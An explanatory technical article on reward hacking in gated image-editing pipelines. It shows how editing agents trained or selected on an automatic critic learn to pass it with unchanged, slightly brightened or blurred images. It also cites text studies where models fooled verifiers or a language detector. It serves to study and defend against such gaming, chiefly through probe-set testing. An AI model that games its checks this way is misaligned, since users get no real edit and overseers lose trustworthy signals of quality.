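# Reward hacking in gated image-editing pipelines: how agents pass a critic without improving the picture

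## What a gated editing pipeline is and what it means to game one

In a gated editing pipeline, AI agents plan and make a change to a picture, and an automatic critic decides whether the system accepts the result. The user supplies an image and an instruction in ordinary language. One component breaks the instruction into steps, another edits the image, and a third compares the result with the original. Developers build such systems because a single pass through an editing model often fails. In *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five professional retouchers labeled candidate edits for 600 requests, and a general-purpose editor had produced nothing usable for 42.7% of the requests.

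The critic's check makes these systems useful, but agents can also game it. If developers train or select agents on the critic's verdict, the agents can end up producing pictures that pass the check but are no better for the user. This is usually called reward hacking.

### One request from start to finish

The running example is a photograph of a brick wall with a shop sign on it and the request "remove the sign from the wall".

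The planner is the agent that turns a request into editing steps. The sign needs only one step, but the planner still has to decide that the bracket and the shadow should go with it and that the window beside it should stay. In EditAgent, the planner lists the operation, the target and the regions to keep. The same underlying model, acting as an analyzer, then expands this into an explicit instruction with at most four conditions that a correct result meets. Some planners also have a rule against empty steps. *IMAGAgent* (2026) requires every planned step to introduce an observable change in the image, but such a rule applies only to the plan, so the photograph can still come back unchanged.

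The editor is the model or tool-using agent that changes the image. EditAgent sends a removal step to a general-purpose editing model and a specialist removal tool in parallel and collects up to three candidate images per attempt.

The critic is the model or program that scores an edit, usually from the source image, the edited image and the instruction. Its execution score measures how fully the editor made the requested change, and its consistency score measures how well the editor preserved everything else. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts both on a scale from 1 to 5. These names are not standard, so comparing two critics requires checking their rubrics. For object removals, the rating prompts in *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026), a project that generates editing data at scale, use "consistency" for how seamless the repair looks and count damage to other objects under instruction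 following.

The gate is the rule that turns the critic's output into a decision to accept or reject an edit. A simple gate for the sign would pass any edit that scores at least 4 on both scales. EditAgent's critic gives every candidate a short note, a pass/fail verdict and a score from 1 to 10, and the system accepts the best candidate only if its verdict is a pass. *Rubric-CEPR* (Thawkar, Patle and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate, which sets a threshold for each applicable check and rejects a candidate that misses any of them, however well it does on the others. Blending scores into a single number is a design choice separate from the gate, and so is a conditional reward, in which one score counts only to the degree that another is high.

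Suppose the first attempt takes the sign off the wall but leaves a smear where the bricks should continue. Xu and colleagues show a real case like this, in which a close-up reveals blurred checks where the removal tool had worked. The critic gives 3 for execution and 5 for consistency, so the gate rejects the edit and sends back the critic's note about the smear. The instruction is revised to include continuing the brick pattern across the gap. The editor starts again from the original photograph, and the second attempt scores 5 on both and passes the gate.

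EditAgent allows three attempts per step and up to two fresh plans per request. If they all fail, it can keep the best attempt and mark it as needing review. The general-purpose editor produced a usable result for only 15 of the 20 test requests to remove text, logos or signage.

The user wants real improvement, meaning an edited image that fulfils the request better than the source did, without unacceptable damage, as judged by a measure the agents were not trained on. The pass rate is the share of all submitted edits that the gate accepts, and an operator can read it directly from the logs. The false acceptance rate is the share of edits without real improvement that the gate accepts. Measuring it takes more work, because someone must first establish independently which edits lack real improvement. When Xu and colleagues ran their system over 163,806 editing turns to produce training data,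 their critic accepted 91.4% of them. This pass rate does not measure how many of those turns a retoucher would also have accepted.

### Three uses of a gate, and the pressure each one applies

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs, so it doesn't require examples of correct answers. The model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-reward outputs more likely.

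Group-relative training is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for one request and rewards each by comparison with the group's average. The version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) appears in several editing systems. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ImageEdit-R1*, draw eight samples per request and compute for each one:

advantage = (its own reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

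A positive advantage makes that kind of output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Only relative rewards matter, so training reinforces an output that scores higher than the other seven in its group, even if all eight are poor. ImageEdit-R1 rewards its planner for output format and for agreement with reference annotations of the actions, subjects and goals in a request. No critic evaluates images during that training, so the planner has no gate to game. Many other systems do use a critic to evaluate images during training, or in a similar role.

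#### Choosing which output to deliver

*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RISE-Agent, in which a verifier accepts a candidate, sends it back for refinement or calls for a new plan. The framework requires no extra training. Even with frozen weights, though, selection creates pressure towards reward hacking, because the user sees whichever of the editor's outputs the critic scored highest.

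Xu and colleagues tested a selector that picks the candidate most similar to the source image. It was the most accurate of four judges on tone and enhancement edits, where the correct result differs little from the source. On style and geometry edits, which call for a visible change, it did no better than a random pick. Such a selector would never rank another candidate above an exact copy of the source, because no image is more similar to the source.

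It is easy to build a critic close to raw similarity by accident, though few people would choose one deliberately. Thawkar and colleagues tested several scoring rules on 210 pairs of edits in which one edit was stronger. A plain product of all their reward components gave too much weight to preservation. It picked the stronger edit in 37% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, and in only 13% of pairs that called for a change of action. No weights changed during the test. The rule they adopted reached 85% overall but only 60% on object removal, the category that the sign example belongs to. With 30 pairs per category, 60% is hard to distinguish from chance.

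Retries make it more likely that a bad edit passes the gate. If a gate wrongly passes one bad edit in ten and the editor cannot do the job, three independent attempts give a 27% chance that the system delivers a bad edit as finished.

#### Choosing which outputs become training data

In Rubric-CEPR, the editor samples four candidates per request, and the best one that passes the gate becomes a target for further training. If none passes, the request adds no target. Xu and colleagues keep only the sessions in which their critic accepted every turn, which leaves about 25,700 training pairs.

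Here the next version of the editor learns to imitate whatever the gate accepts, so if the gate wrongly passes blurred signs, the editor will learn to blur them. The filter also affects which kinds of edit the editor trains on. When Thawkar and colleagues ran a looser self-training loop, most of the few clean targets were easy colour edits, and almost none were removals or replacements. An editor trained that way could raise its pass rate without getting any better at removing signs.

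The judge's scores also shape the planner. In *From Plans to Pixels*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and Lee (2026) delete from their plans any step whose best achievable score falls below a threshold, then retrain the planner on what is left. This is sensible when the available tools cannot perform the step. But because the rule uses only scores, it would also delete a step that the tools perform well but the judge scores poorly.

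#### Supplying the reward itself

The most direct arrangement uses the verdict, or the scores behind it, as a reward in reinforcement learning. *VibeEdit* (2026) uses the answers to a list of yes/no questions, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use execution and consistency scores. In *JarvisEvo* (2025), a photo-editing agent scores its own work, and part of the reward for each attempt is the share of other attempts at the same task that it outscored.

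Reinforcement learning on the critic's score applies the most pressure, since training moves the weights toward whatever raises that score, including outputs that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric. If the gate only controls delivery, a bad edit that scores well gets through only when the editor happens to produce one. Reinforcement learning can make the editor produce such edits regularly, even if they were rare at first.

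Real systems mix these uses. Sundara Rajan and colleagues aim to maximise the judge's score over a whole editing run. They approximate this by finding the highest-scoring choices of tool and region and training the agent to reproduce them. At delivery, a smaller verifier trained to copy the same judge picks among the top few candidates for each step. An error in the judge can therefore enter at several points. However, they report that the gains carried over to human preference in user studies, which is evidence against serious gaming in their case.

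### Reward hacking, trivial edits and honest failures

*JarvisEvo* describes reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward signal to get high scores without improving at editing. In a gated pipeline, this means that when agents are trained or selected on the critic's verdict, their edits pass more often or score higher without a matching improvement in the edits themselves. *JarvisEvo* attributes the problem to the reward model staying fixed while the editing agent keeps changing. That explains how the problem grows during training, but it is probably too narrow to be a full account, because the selection tests above found much the same outcome with a fixed editor and a badly weighted score.

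By this definition, an agent can game the pipeline without intending to deceive. In *Trust Your Critic*, the editor drifted toward near-copies of its input because the consistency score was easier to raise than the execution score. Optimisation alone is enough to explain that drift.

A trivial edit is an unchanged, nearly unchanged or irrelevantly changed image that the system presents as a finished edit. When no method in EditAgent produces a candidate for a step, the system leaves the image as it was, but this is not a trivial edit because the system records that the step did not happen.

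An honest failure attempts the requested change and falls short. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the requested edit is winter with snow outside the window, and the general-purpose editor puts the snow on the television screen. An auditor often cannot tell a trivial edit from a failed attempt by looking at one image, because a weak editor may also return a photograph almost untouched. The trend during training is more informative. If near-copies become more common and the pass rate rises with them, the gate is rewarding them.

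A correct edit can also be small. If the sign is a brass plaque that fills 1% of the frame, removing it perfectly leaves the other 99% unchanged. Critics also make the opposite mistake and mark down small, correct edits. *EditScore* (2025), which presents a family of critics built for reinforcement learning, shows a portrait retouch with subtle skin smoothing that its critic scored at 0. A gate that requires a large change would therefore replace one error with another. Xu and colleagues instruct their critic that "the request, not the amount of change, decides what is right".

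### Four outputs for the sign

The scores below apply the definitions of execution and consistency by hand, as a careful person might. No critic produced them.

| Output | Execution | Consistency | What it is | Why a lenient critic might pass it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign removed, bricks continue | 5 | 5 | Correct edit | It should pass |
| Image unchanged | 1 | 5 | Trivial edit | The picture has no flaws and nothing outside the request has moved |
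| Whole image slightly brighter | 1 | 4 | Trivial edit | Something has changed and the picture still looks clean |
| Sign blurred | 2 | 5 | Partial failure | Nobody can read the sign any more |

An unchanged photograph scores well wherever points for preservation and quality can make up for points lost by not making the requested edit. The evaluation rubric in *ImageEdit-R1* allots 4 points to fulfilling the request, 3 to image quality and 3 to preservation, so a flawless photograph returned untouched could score 6 out of 10. Similarly, Thawkar and colleagues found that unchanged, corrupted and wrongly edited images still received between 0.39 and 0.60 on a single blended score.

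A builder who notices unchanged images getting through might add a rule that rejects any output identical to the source. Slightly brightening the photograph gets around this rule because it changes nearly the whole frame. *VibeEdit* addresses this with a question about whether the image outside the intended edit kept its original style and colour palette. The question works only if the critic notices the shift, and a faint one is easy to miss.

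The blurred sign is the hardest of the four to classify. The blur is in the right place and does part of what the user wanted, so it is not a trivial edit, and a single case is best treated as an honest failure. It becomes reward hacking if the gate keeps passing blurred signs and the editor settles on blurring as a result. Critics are known to misjudge partial success. In one *EditScore* example with a compound request, the critic correctly recognised that an object had been removed but failed to penalise a wrong colour change. Adding together the removal scales in *ScaleEdit-12M* would create a related problem. A blurred sign would plausibly get 2 out of 3 for instruction following, since fragments of the target remain, and 2 out of 3 for visible blur. The untouched photograph would get 1 and 3, for the same total.

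## Why passing can be easier than improving

Returning the photograph of the wall unchanged doesn't help the user, but it may pass the gate more often than trying to remove the sign. Whether it does depends on four probabilities.

### When a trivial edit pays better than an attempt

Let s be the probability that a real attempt succeeds. The gate passes successful edits with probability a, botched attempts with probability b and trivial edits with probability f. A real attempt can pass in two ways. Either the editor succeeds and the critic recognises the success, which has probability s·a, or the editor botches the job and the critic misses it, which has probability (1 − s)·b. If a pass is worth 1 and a rejection 0, the trivial edit earns more on average whenever

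f > s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose the editor removes signs successfully half the time (s = 0.5) and the critic judges 95% of real attempts correctly (a = 0.95, b = 0.05). The right-hand side is then 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.50. If the gate also passes 60% of unchanged photographs (f = 0.6), the editor gets more reward by leaving the sign in place. The critic's accuracy on real attempts doesn't prevent this because it doesn't determine f, which must be measured separately.

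Harder requests lower the threshold. The table keeps a and b at the same values and changes only the editor's success rate.

| Success rate s | A trivial edit pays better when f exceeds | Botched share of the attempts that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 1.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 50% |

EditAgent's general-purpose editor succeeded on roughly 75% of text, logo and signage edits. With that editor, this gate could pass 70% of unchanged photographs and an agent would still earn more reward by attempting the edit. If the editor succeeds on only 5% of attempts at a request, passing even 10% of unchanged photographs makes it more rewarding to leave the picture alone. The same gate can therefore be safe for one category of edit and easy to game for another.

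The editor can learn to favor trivial edits without access to any of these numbers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers (programs or models that check outputs, as a critic does), assumes only that the model gets repeated reward feedback and can't see the verifier's code. Group-relative training uses that feedback to reinforce outputs that score above the average. Let T be the right-hand side of the inequality, the pass rate of real attempts, and let q be the share of the editor's outputs that are trivial edits. The average pass rate is then q·f + (1 − q)·T, and a trivial edit beats that average by (1 − q)(f − T). This is positive exactly when f is greater than T, so training makes trivial edits more common whenever the inequality holds.

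Training also reinforces successful attempts more than botched ones, so s can rise at the same time. In the example with f = 0.60, real attempts start to do better than copying the input once s passes (f − b)/(a − b), or about 0.61. The editor may reach that point before it learns to copy. But copying takes almost no skill, unlike removing a sign, so it is easier to learn.

Experiments on text and games support the idea that harder tasks encourage hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with loopholes, at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, loophole use rose with difficulty, though there were only ten games per setting. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) comes closer to testing the inequality. On easier tasks, one of two models kept solving problems legitimately, while the other, which solved fewer of them, went back to hacking.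 The researchers then capped how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. Both models returned to hacking sooner as the cap tightened, as expected if the reward for honest work matters and not just the presence of a loophole.

Making a loophole harder to find seems mainly to delay the hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with a hint that gave away the answer, and varied how many steps it took to decode the hint. More steps delayed the hacking, but every version ended with a reward close to 1.0. Returning an image unchanged is about as simple as a loophole can be, so an editing agent would probably find it early.

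### What a pass/fail reward hides

Suppose the editor makes eight attempts at removing the sign and six pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, or about +0.58, and each failure gets about −1.73. If one of the six passes is a flawless removal and another is the untouched photograph, training reinforces both equally. One of the two failures might be a nearly perfect removal with a faint smear, and training discourages it three times as strongly as it reinforces the untouched photograph.

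If all eight outputs in a group pass the gate, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The group then provides no training signal, even if all eight outputs are copies of the input. The reward therefore does not correct an editor that has converged on a trivial edit the gate always accepts.

Something similar has happened with text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that trained models on mathematics problems against a binary judge. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. An empty answer is the closest text equivalent of an unchanged photograph, since it requires no work and contains nothing for the judge to fault.

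Many systems reduce rewards to 0 or 1 to make the verifier harder to hack, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A binary reward gives the editor no credit for raising a score from 4.2 to 4.6 by exploiting the critic's scoring, but every false acceptance still earns the full reward.

Average reward can also rise while the pictures get worse. If the gate accepts 60% of outputs and a tenth of those are bad, 54% of all outputs are good. If acceptance later reaches 75% but two-fifths of the accepted outputs are bad, only 45% are good. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, state the general condition. Let p be the acceptance rate and q the bad share of accepted outputs. Correctness falls at any moment when

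p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards bad ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from accepting more. The analysis assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct output. It also includes a feedback loop in which accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs so, other things equal, a larger share strengthens the push towards more of them.

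You can't tell from the training log alone whether an agent is passing the critic without improving the picture. Moya and colleagues prove that the log of prompts, outputs and verdicts has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted outputs are wrong, as long as nothing in it carries information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. A builder who counts near-copies among the accepted edits adds such information, because an unchanged photograph cannot fulfil a request to remove a sign. Someone has to look at the picture to find a smear that the critic misses.

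### What retries do to the error rate

The 27% chance of delivering a bad edit, calculated earlier for three independent attempts at a job the editor cannot do, keeps growing with further retries. Over five attempts it becomes

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Real verdicts on the same request are unlikely to be independent, because the five attempts share a source photograph, an instruction and a critic. If the critic misses the sign once because it is so small, it will probably miss it all five times. If the sign is easy to detect, all five failures may be obvious. In the extreme case, the critic always errs on one request in ten and never on the others, so the first bad attempt passes on 10% of requests and further attempts don't raise that rate.

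Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this dependence in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions and found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within a group. At that level, eight verdicts are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Xin points out that some of the correlation may arise because a group shares one question and questions differ in difficulty. That hardly matters for retries, because an operator who averages over all requests will see the dependence whatever causes it.

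Suppose each request has its own false acceptance rate, these rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.10, and verdicts on the same request have a correlation of 0.53. The chance of a false acceptance over five attempts is then about 0.20, compared with 0.41 if the verdicts were independent. The correlation comes from rule-based checkers of mathematics answers, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for image critics. If the editor revises its work using the critic's notes, later attempts target the critic's stated objections, which may raise the false acceptance rate per attempt above what this model assumes.

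Most editors succeed sometimes, so an operator also wants to know what share of accepted edits are good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits overall success into the chance that any attempt passes and the share of passes that are correct, assuming independent attempts at a given task. In the notation above, the correct share is s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b). For one request with a fixed success rate, this share is the same on every attempt. Across many requests, it falls on later attempts because the easy requests pass early and the hard ones remain. When s is 0.05, half of the passing attempts are botched (last column of the table).

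*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect for mathematics problems, where an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false acceptance. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already found it in code generation. It concluded that the best number of attempts is zero if a false acceptance does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct solution.

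More recent evidence is less clear. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) ran a retry loop on coding tasks that stopped as soon as a program passed a public check. Hidden tests then rejected 25 of the 69 accepted programs from one model and 11 of 62 from another. Most of the rejected programs (17 and 9) were first answers, which the loop had accepted without a retry. Among programs accepted after a retry, the hidden tests rejected 8 of 15 from the first model and 2 of 13 from the second. Programs accepted after a retry look less reliable than first answers for the first model but not for the second, though these counts are too small to settle much.

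### One policy, several faulty verifiers

In most studies of reward hacking, researchers can't compute the true quality of each output, so they infer the damage from separate tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task unrelated to images, where a program can compute that quality exactly. A small language model reads an access-control policy and a decision to allow or block an AI agent's tool call, then writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a program to work out which features determined each decision.

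The true reward depends on both how many of the features cited in the explanation mattered and how many of the features that mattered were cited. The researchers built seven kinds of faulty verifier, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps, and also scored every output with the exact verifier. The exact scores affected training only in control runs, which used them as the reward.

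Every run started from a true reward of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. This table gives a selection of the runs.

| Reward used in training | True reward at the end | Steps without signal | Average features cited, start to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact reward (control) | 0.838 | 11 of 150 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667 | 68 of 150 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Outcome-only check | 0.714 | 137 of 150 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
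| 30% random noise | 0.641 | 0 of 150 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 of 150 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The sufficiency proxy rewards an explanation when the features it cites are together enough to determine the decision. It doesn't penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. By the end, the held-out explanations averaged 0.940 on the proxy, while their true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and scored 1.00 on the proxy but 0.55 on the exact verifier. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

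In a separate run, the outcome-only check failed differently. It passed any explanation that contained the right decision word, and nearly every explanation did from the beginning. Whole groups got identical rewards, so 137 of 150 steps provided no training signal. The model mostly stopped learning rather than learning a trick, while its reward from the check stayed at 1.000. Its true reward fell slightly to 0.714, a drop smaller than the standard error of 0.024.

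An editing pipeline could fail in either of these ways. Like the sufficiency proxy, a consistency score has a blind spot, since leaving the sign on the wall doesn't lower it. A gate that passes nearly everything resembles the outcome-only check.

In these runs, random noise did about as much harm as the sufficiency proxy, so the paper's title needs qualifying. One difference is that under noise the verifier's score was lower than the true score, so it would not have falsely reassured a developer. Arunkumar and colleagues also found that verifiers that overrate outputs did more damage for a given amount of misranking. The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it was tested in only one run, and its rankings were mostly right.

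The main result replicated in direction, but the effect was smaller. When the researchers repeated the sufficiency run ten times on a second implementation, the trained model ended below its control every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven cases. The shortfall was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and several attempts to explain the difference failed. The researchers trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

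Skalse and colleagues formalised the general pattern, reward hacking, in 2022. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising against a learned reward model eventually lowers the score from a reference model.

### Whether a strict gate removes the incentive

A strict enough gate removes the incentive to make trivial edits. On a given request, the incentive disappears when f is no greater than s·a + (1 − s)·b. A gate that never passes a trivial edit always meets this condition, because f is then zero. For the condition to hold on every request, including those the editor cannot do at all, f must be no greater than b, which means the gate must pass trivial edits no more often than it passes botched attempts.

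Making the gate stricter across the board doesn't make real attempts more likely to pass than trivial edits. Say the critic accepts 60% of trivial edits, 95% of real attempts that improve the picture and 5% of those that don't. If half of real attempts improve the picture, 50% of them pass overall. A tougher rule that halves all three acceptance rates lets through 30% of trivial edits and 25% of real attempts, so trivial edits still pass more often. The rule has to lower the acceptance rate for trivial edits more than for real ones, and whether it can depends on what the critic can see and how the pipeline weights its scores.

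The condition also has to hold for every shortcut the editor can learn, not just for the average one. A gate might reject every unchanged photograph and still pass 70% of slightly brightened ones. Blurring the sign counts as a botched attempt, but if the gate passes blurred signs far more often than other botched attempts, the same inequality has to be applied to blurring separately, using its own acceptance rate. Blurring can then turn out to pass more often than a real attempt at the edit.

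In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show that a verifier's average error rate can be misleading. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers close to the correct one, then made it stricter by accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer. The stricter verifier made fewer false acceptances at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the one-sided errors pushed them steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

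In another of their tests, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", a model learned to write Python-like code that it could not run and then give an arbitrary number as the result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. Some of these verifier errors were harmless, however. When the wrongly rewarded behaviour was initially rare and tended to come with wrong answers, it usually faded, because it seldom appeared and answers without it did better. By analogy, an editor that almost never returns its input unchanged is probably safer under an imperfect gate than one that already does so often.

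Strictness also has a drawback, because the editor can't learn from the reward on requests that it always fails. If each attempt passes with probability p, all eight attempts in a group get the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.05 that is 66%, nearly always because all eight failed. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had no correct attempt in its group for 45.6% of the problems in a standard mathematics set, and still had none for 39.9% after a full pass of training.

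When a single trivial edit does pass on such a request and the other seven attempts fail, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, more than four times the +0.58 that each pass received in the group with six passes. A strict gate makes these events rarer but gives each one more weight, so their rarity offers less protection on hard requests than it seems to.

Wrongly rejecting good work still seems less dangerous than accepting bad work. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. Training slowed at first and then recovered, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. Gupta and Joshi report that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections when verifiers are equally good overall at separating good from bad. They also note that researchers disagree about what to prioritize as a result.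 Some favor precision, and others favor the difference between the true and false acceptance rates.

The inequality implies that catching trivial edits is worth a fair number of false rejections. Suppose a builder cuts f from 0.60 to 0.10, which lowers a from 0.95 to 0.70 and leaves b at 0.05. At s = 0.5, real attempts then pass 37.5% of the time and trivial edits 10%. A trivial edit is more likely to pass than a real attempt only on requests where the editor succeeds less than about 8% of the time.

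## Testing the gate before anything is trained on it

A builder can estimate a, b and f before training by running the gate on a probe set, a collection of edits of known quality. A few hundred images and the critic calls to score them cost far less than a training run that teaches the editor to return the photograph unchanged.

### Building the probe set

Every source image in the test set needs a request that calls for a change. If a photograph shows no sign, returning it unchanged is the right answer to "remove the sign", and the gate is correct to accept it. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) describes a screening step that keeps a source only if it shows the subject with its original attribute and doesn't already show the target attribute. One model screens the sources and a different one judges candidates during generation, so the judge's blind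 spots don't affect which sources are kept.

For each source and instruction, the builder prepares six images and records whether the gate accepts each one.

| Kind | What it looks like for the sign | One way to make it | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid edit | Sign, bracket and shadow gone, bricks continue | A photograph of the wall without the sign, or a retoucher's work | Accept |
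| Unchanged source | The original photograph | Copy the file | Reject |
| Nearly unchanged | Sign still there, faint differences everywhere | Tell the editor to preserve everything, or brighten slightly | Reject |
| Partial edit | Lettering still faintly visible | Move the edited region part of the way back to the source | Reject |
| Wrong edit | Window gone, sign still there | Run the editor on a different instruction | Reject |
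| Corrupted edit | Sign gone, wall badly smeared | Damage a valid edit | Reject |

The nearly unchanged image needs its own row because an editor told to change nothing still re-renders the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used such re-rendered copies as controls on 500 images. In one test, a model judging whether a sentence fitted the picture changed its answer on 3.6% of the copies, compared with 9.4% of the images from which the editor had removed an object. Because some answers changed even on the copies, a critic might also treat a re-rendered copy differently from an exact one.

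A tester can make partial and corrupted edits from a finished one. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) move the edited region back towards the source at three strengths, and separately blur it. They use these known failures to check whether their automatic validators detect real damage, and undamaged images to count false alarms.

Editing software can produce colour and tone failures of an exact size. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores each edit as a program of tool settings, so running the program at half strength gives a partial edit that nobody has to grade by eye. This helps because people judge amounts unreliably. When human raters saw the target beside each candidate, they accepted only 12 of 15 exact matches and wrongly accepted 15% of the half-strength edits.

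The critic should score every image several times. Huang and colleagues rated 200 samples twice with each of five judge models, changing nothing in between. On a ten-point scale, the ratings moved by roughly 0.2 points on average for the steadiest judge and by 1.3 to 1.5 points for the least steady. An edit that scores close to the gate's threshold can therefore pass on one call and fail on the next, which a single call per image would miss.

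The builder should report acceptance separately for each kind of image. Suppose a probe set has 100 images of each kind, and the gate accepts 60 unchanged photographs but none of the other 400 bad images. The pooled false acceptance rate is only 12%, yet in the earlier example, where the editor succeeds half the time, accepting 60% of unchanged photographs was enough to make copying more rewarding than trying. The unchanged and nearly unchanged images give separate estimates of f. The partial, wrong and corrupted images give an estimate of b after the builder weights them by how often the editor fails in each way.

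### How Rubric-CEPR checks an edit

Rubric-CEPR is the most useful example because its gate consists of separate checks and its developers tested the gate on controls. Its planner writes an instruction and a structured specification of what must appear, what must be gone and what must stay. For the sign, the specification would require bare brick where the sign hung, no sign, and the same window and surrounding wall. The editor then samples several candidates, four in the main run. A frozen critic scores them, so the standard doesn't shift as the editor learns.

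This critic uses the editor's own internal features. It turns each line of the specification into a short text prompt and measures how well an image matches it:

support = ½ × (1 + cosine similarity between the image features and the text features)

Support runs from 0 to 1. The critic also computes the gain, which is the support in the edited image minus the support in the source. An exact copy of the source has a gain of zero on every prompt.

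From these measurements, Thawkar and colleagues build the following checks:

- The source must contain the thing that the request refers to.
- The new state must be present, and more so than in the source.
- The old state must have weakened, and must also be weak in absolute terms. A sign that has merely faded can satisfy the first half of this check and fail the second.
- The content that the specification names for preservation must match the source, and so must the image more generally.
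- The result must fit the true instruction better than it fits deliberately wrong alternatives.
- The changed area must have a plausible size, without drift across the whole frame.
- For some edit types, the vision-language model inside the editor must also answer yes to a question about whether the edit succeeded.

The critic combines the edit scores into a geometric mean E (multiply n scores and take the nth root) and the preservation scores into another, P. The reward is

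R = G × √(E × P)

G is 1 if every applicable check reaches its own threshold and √(E × P) reaches a minimum as well. Otherwise G is 0.

In the blurred-sign example, with invented scores, the new state gets 0.60, absence of the old state 0.35, the two comparisons with wrong alternatives 0.60 and 0.50, and preservation 0.95. E is then about 0.50 and √(E × P) about 0.69, far above the minimum of roughly 0.3. But the lettering is still on the wall, and the score for absence of the old state is below its threshold of 0.42, so the reward is 0 regardless of the high preservation score.

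### What the controls showed

Thawkar and colleagues tested a broad version of this gate on valid edits and three kinds of control. They also tested versions with parts removed or relaxed. The table gives the share of each kind that passed.

| Version of the gate | Valid | Unchanged | Corrupted | Wrong edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full gate | 50.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the changed-region check | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
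| Without the object detector | 68.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the vision-language check | 40.0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Basic reward, no rubric checks | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The full gate accepted about half of the valid edits and none of the controls. The single blended score gave the same three kinds of control between 0.39 and 0.60. If that score is on the same scale as the gate's minimum of about 0.3, a rule based on the minimum alone would accept typical controls of all three kinds.

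Separating the controls by kind also shows where the reward is weak, which an average over the three kinds would obscure. With the gate switched off, the reward ranked a valid edit above a wrong one 96% of the time and above a corrupted one 92% of the time. It ranked a valid edit above an unchanged image only 46% of the time, slightly below chance.

The ranking test on 210 pairs of edits, described earlier, measures how well the reward ranks one edit above another. A pipeline needs this ability to choose the best candidate among those that pass, but the test provides little evidence about how the gate handles unchanged images. The rubric also doesn't account for much of the reward's 84.8% accuracy on those pairs, since the contrastive edit score alone reached 84% and the vision-language check alone reached 81%.

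Thawkar and colleagues keep the vision-language check because removing it let in 4.8% of corrupted edits. But removing it also cut acceptance of valid edits from 50.5% to 40.0%. An image has to pass every check in the gate, so dropping one can't by itself cause more images to be rejected. The version without the check must therefore differ from the full gate in some other way, and the 4.8% isn't clean evidence of what the check contributes.

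The gate in this test also differs from the one in the main training run. The main run concentrated on isolating objects and used narrower checks, such as whether the background was clean and the object complete. The zeros in the table come from the broader gate tested here. Anyone who borrows the design should run the probe set on the exact combination of checks and thresholds that will select the training data.

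### What zero acceptances can establish

Zero acceptances in a small test don't show that the gate never accepts such images. If the gate really accepts a share p of unchanged photographs, the chance of seeing no acceptances in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If the gate accepts none of 30 controls, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate is still around 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 controls of the same kind with no acceptances, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

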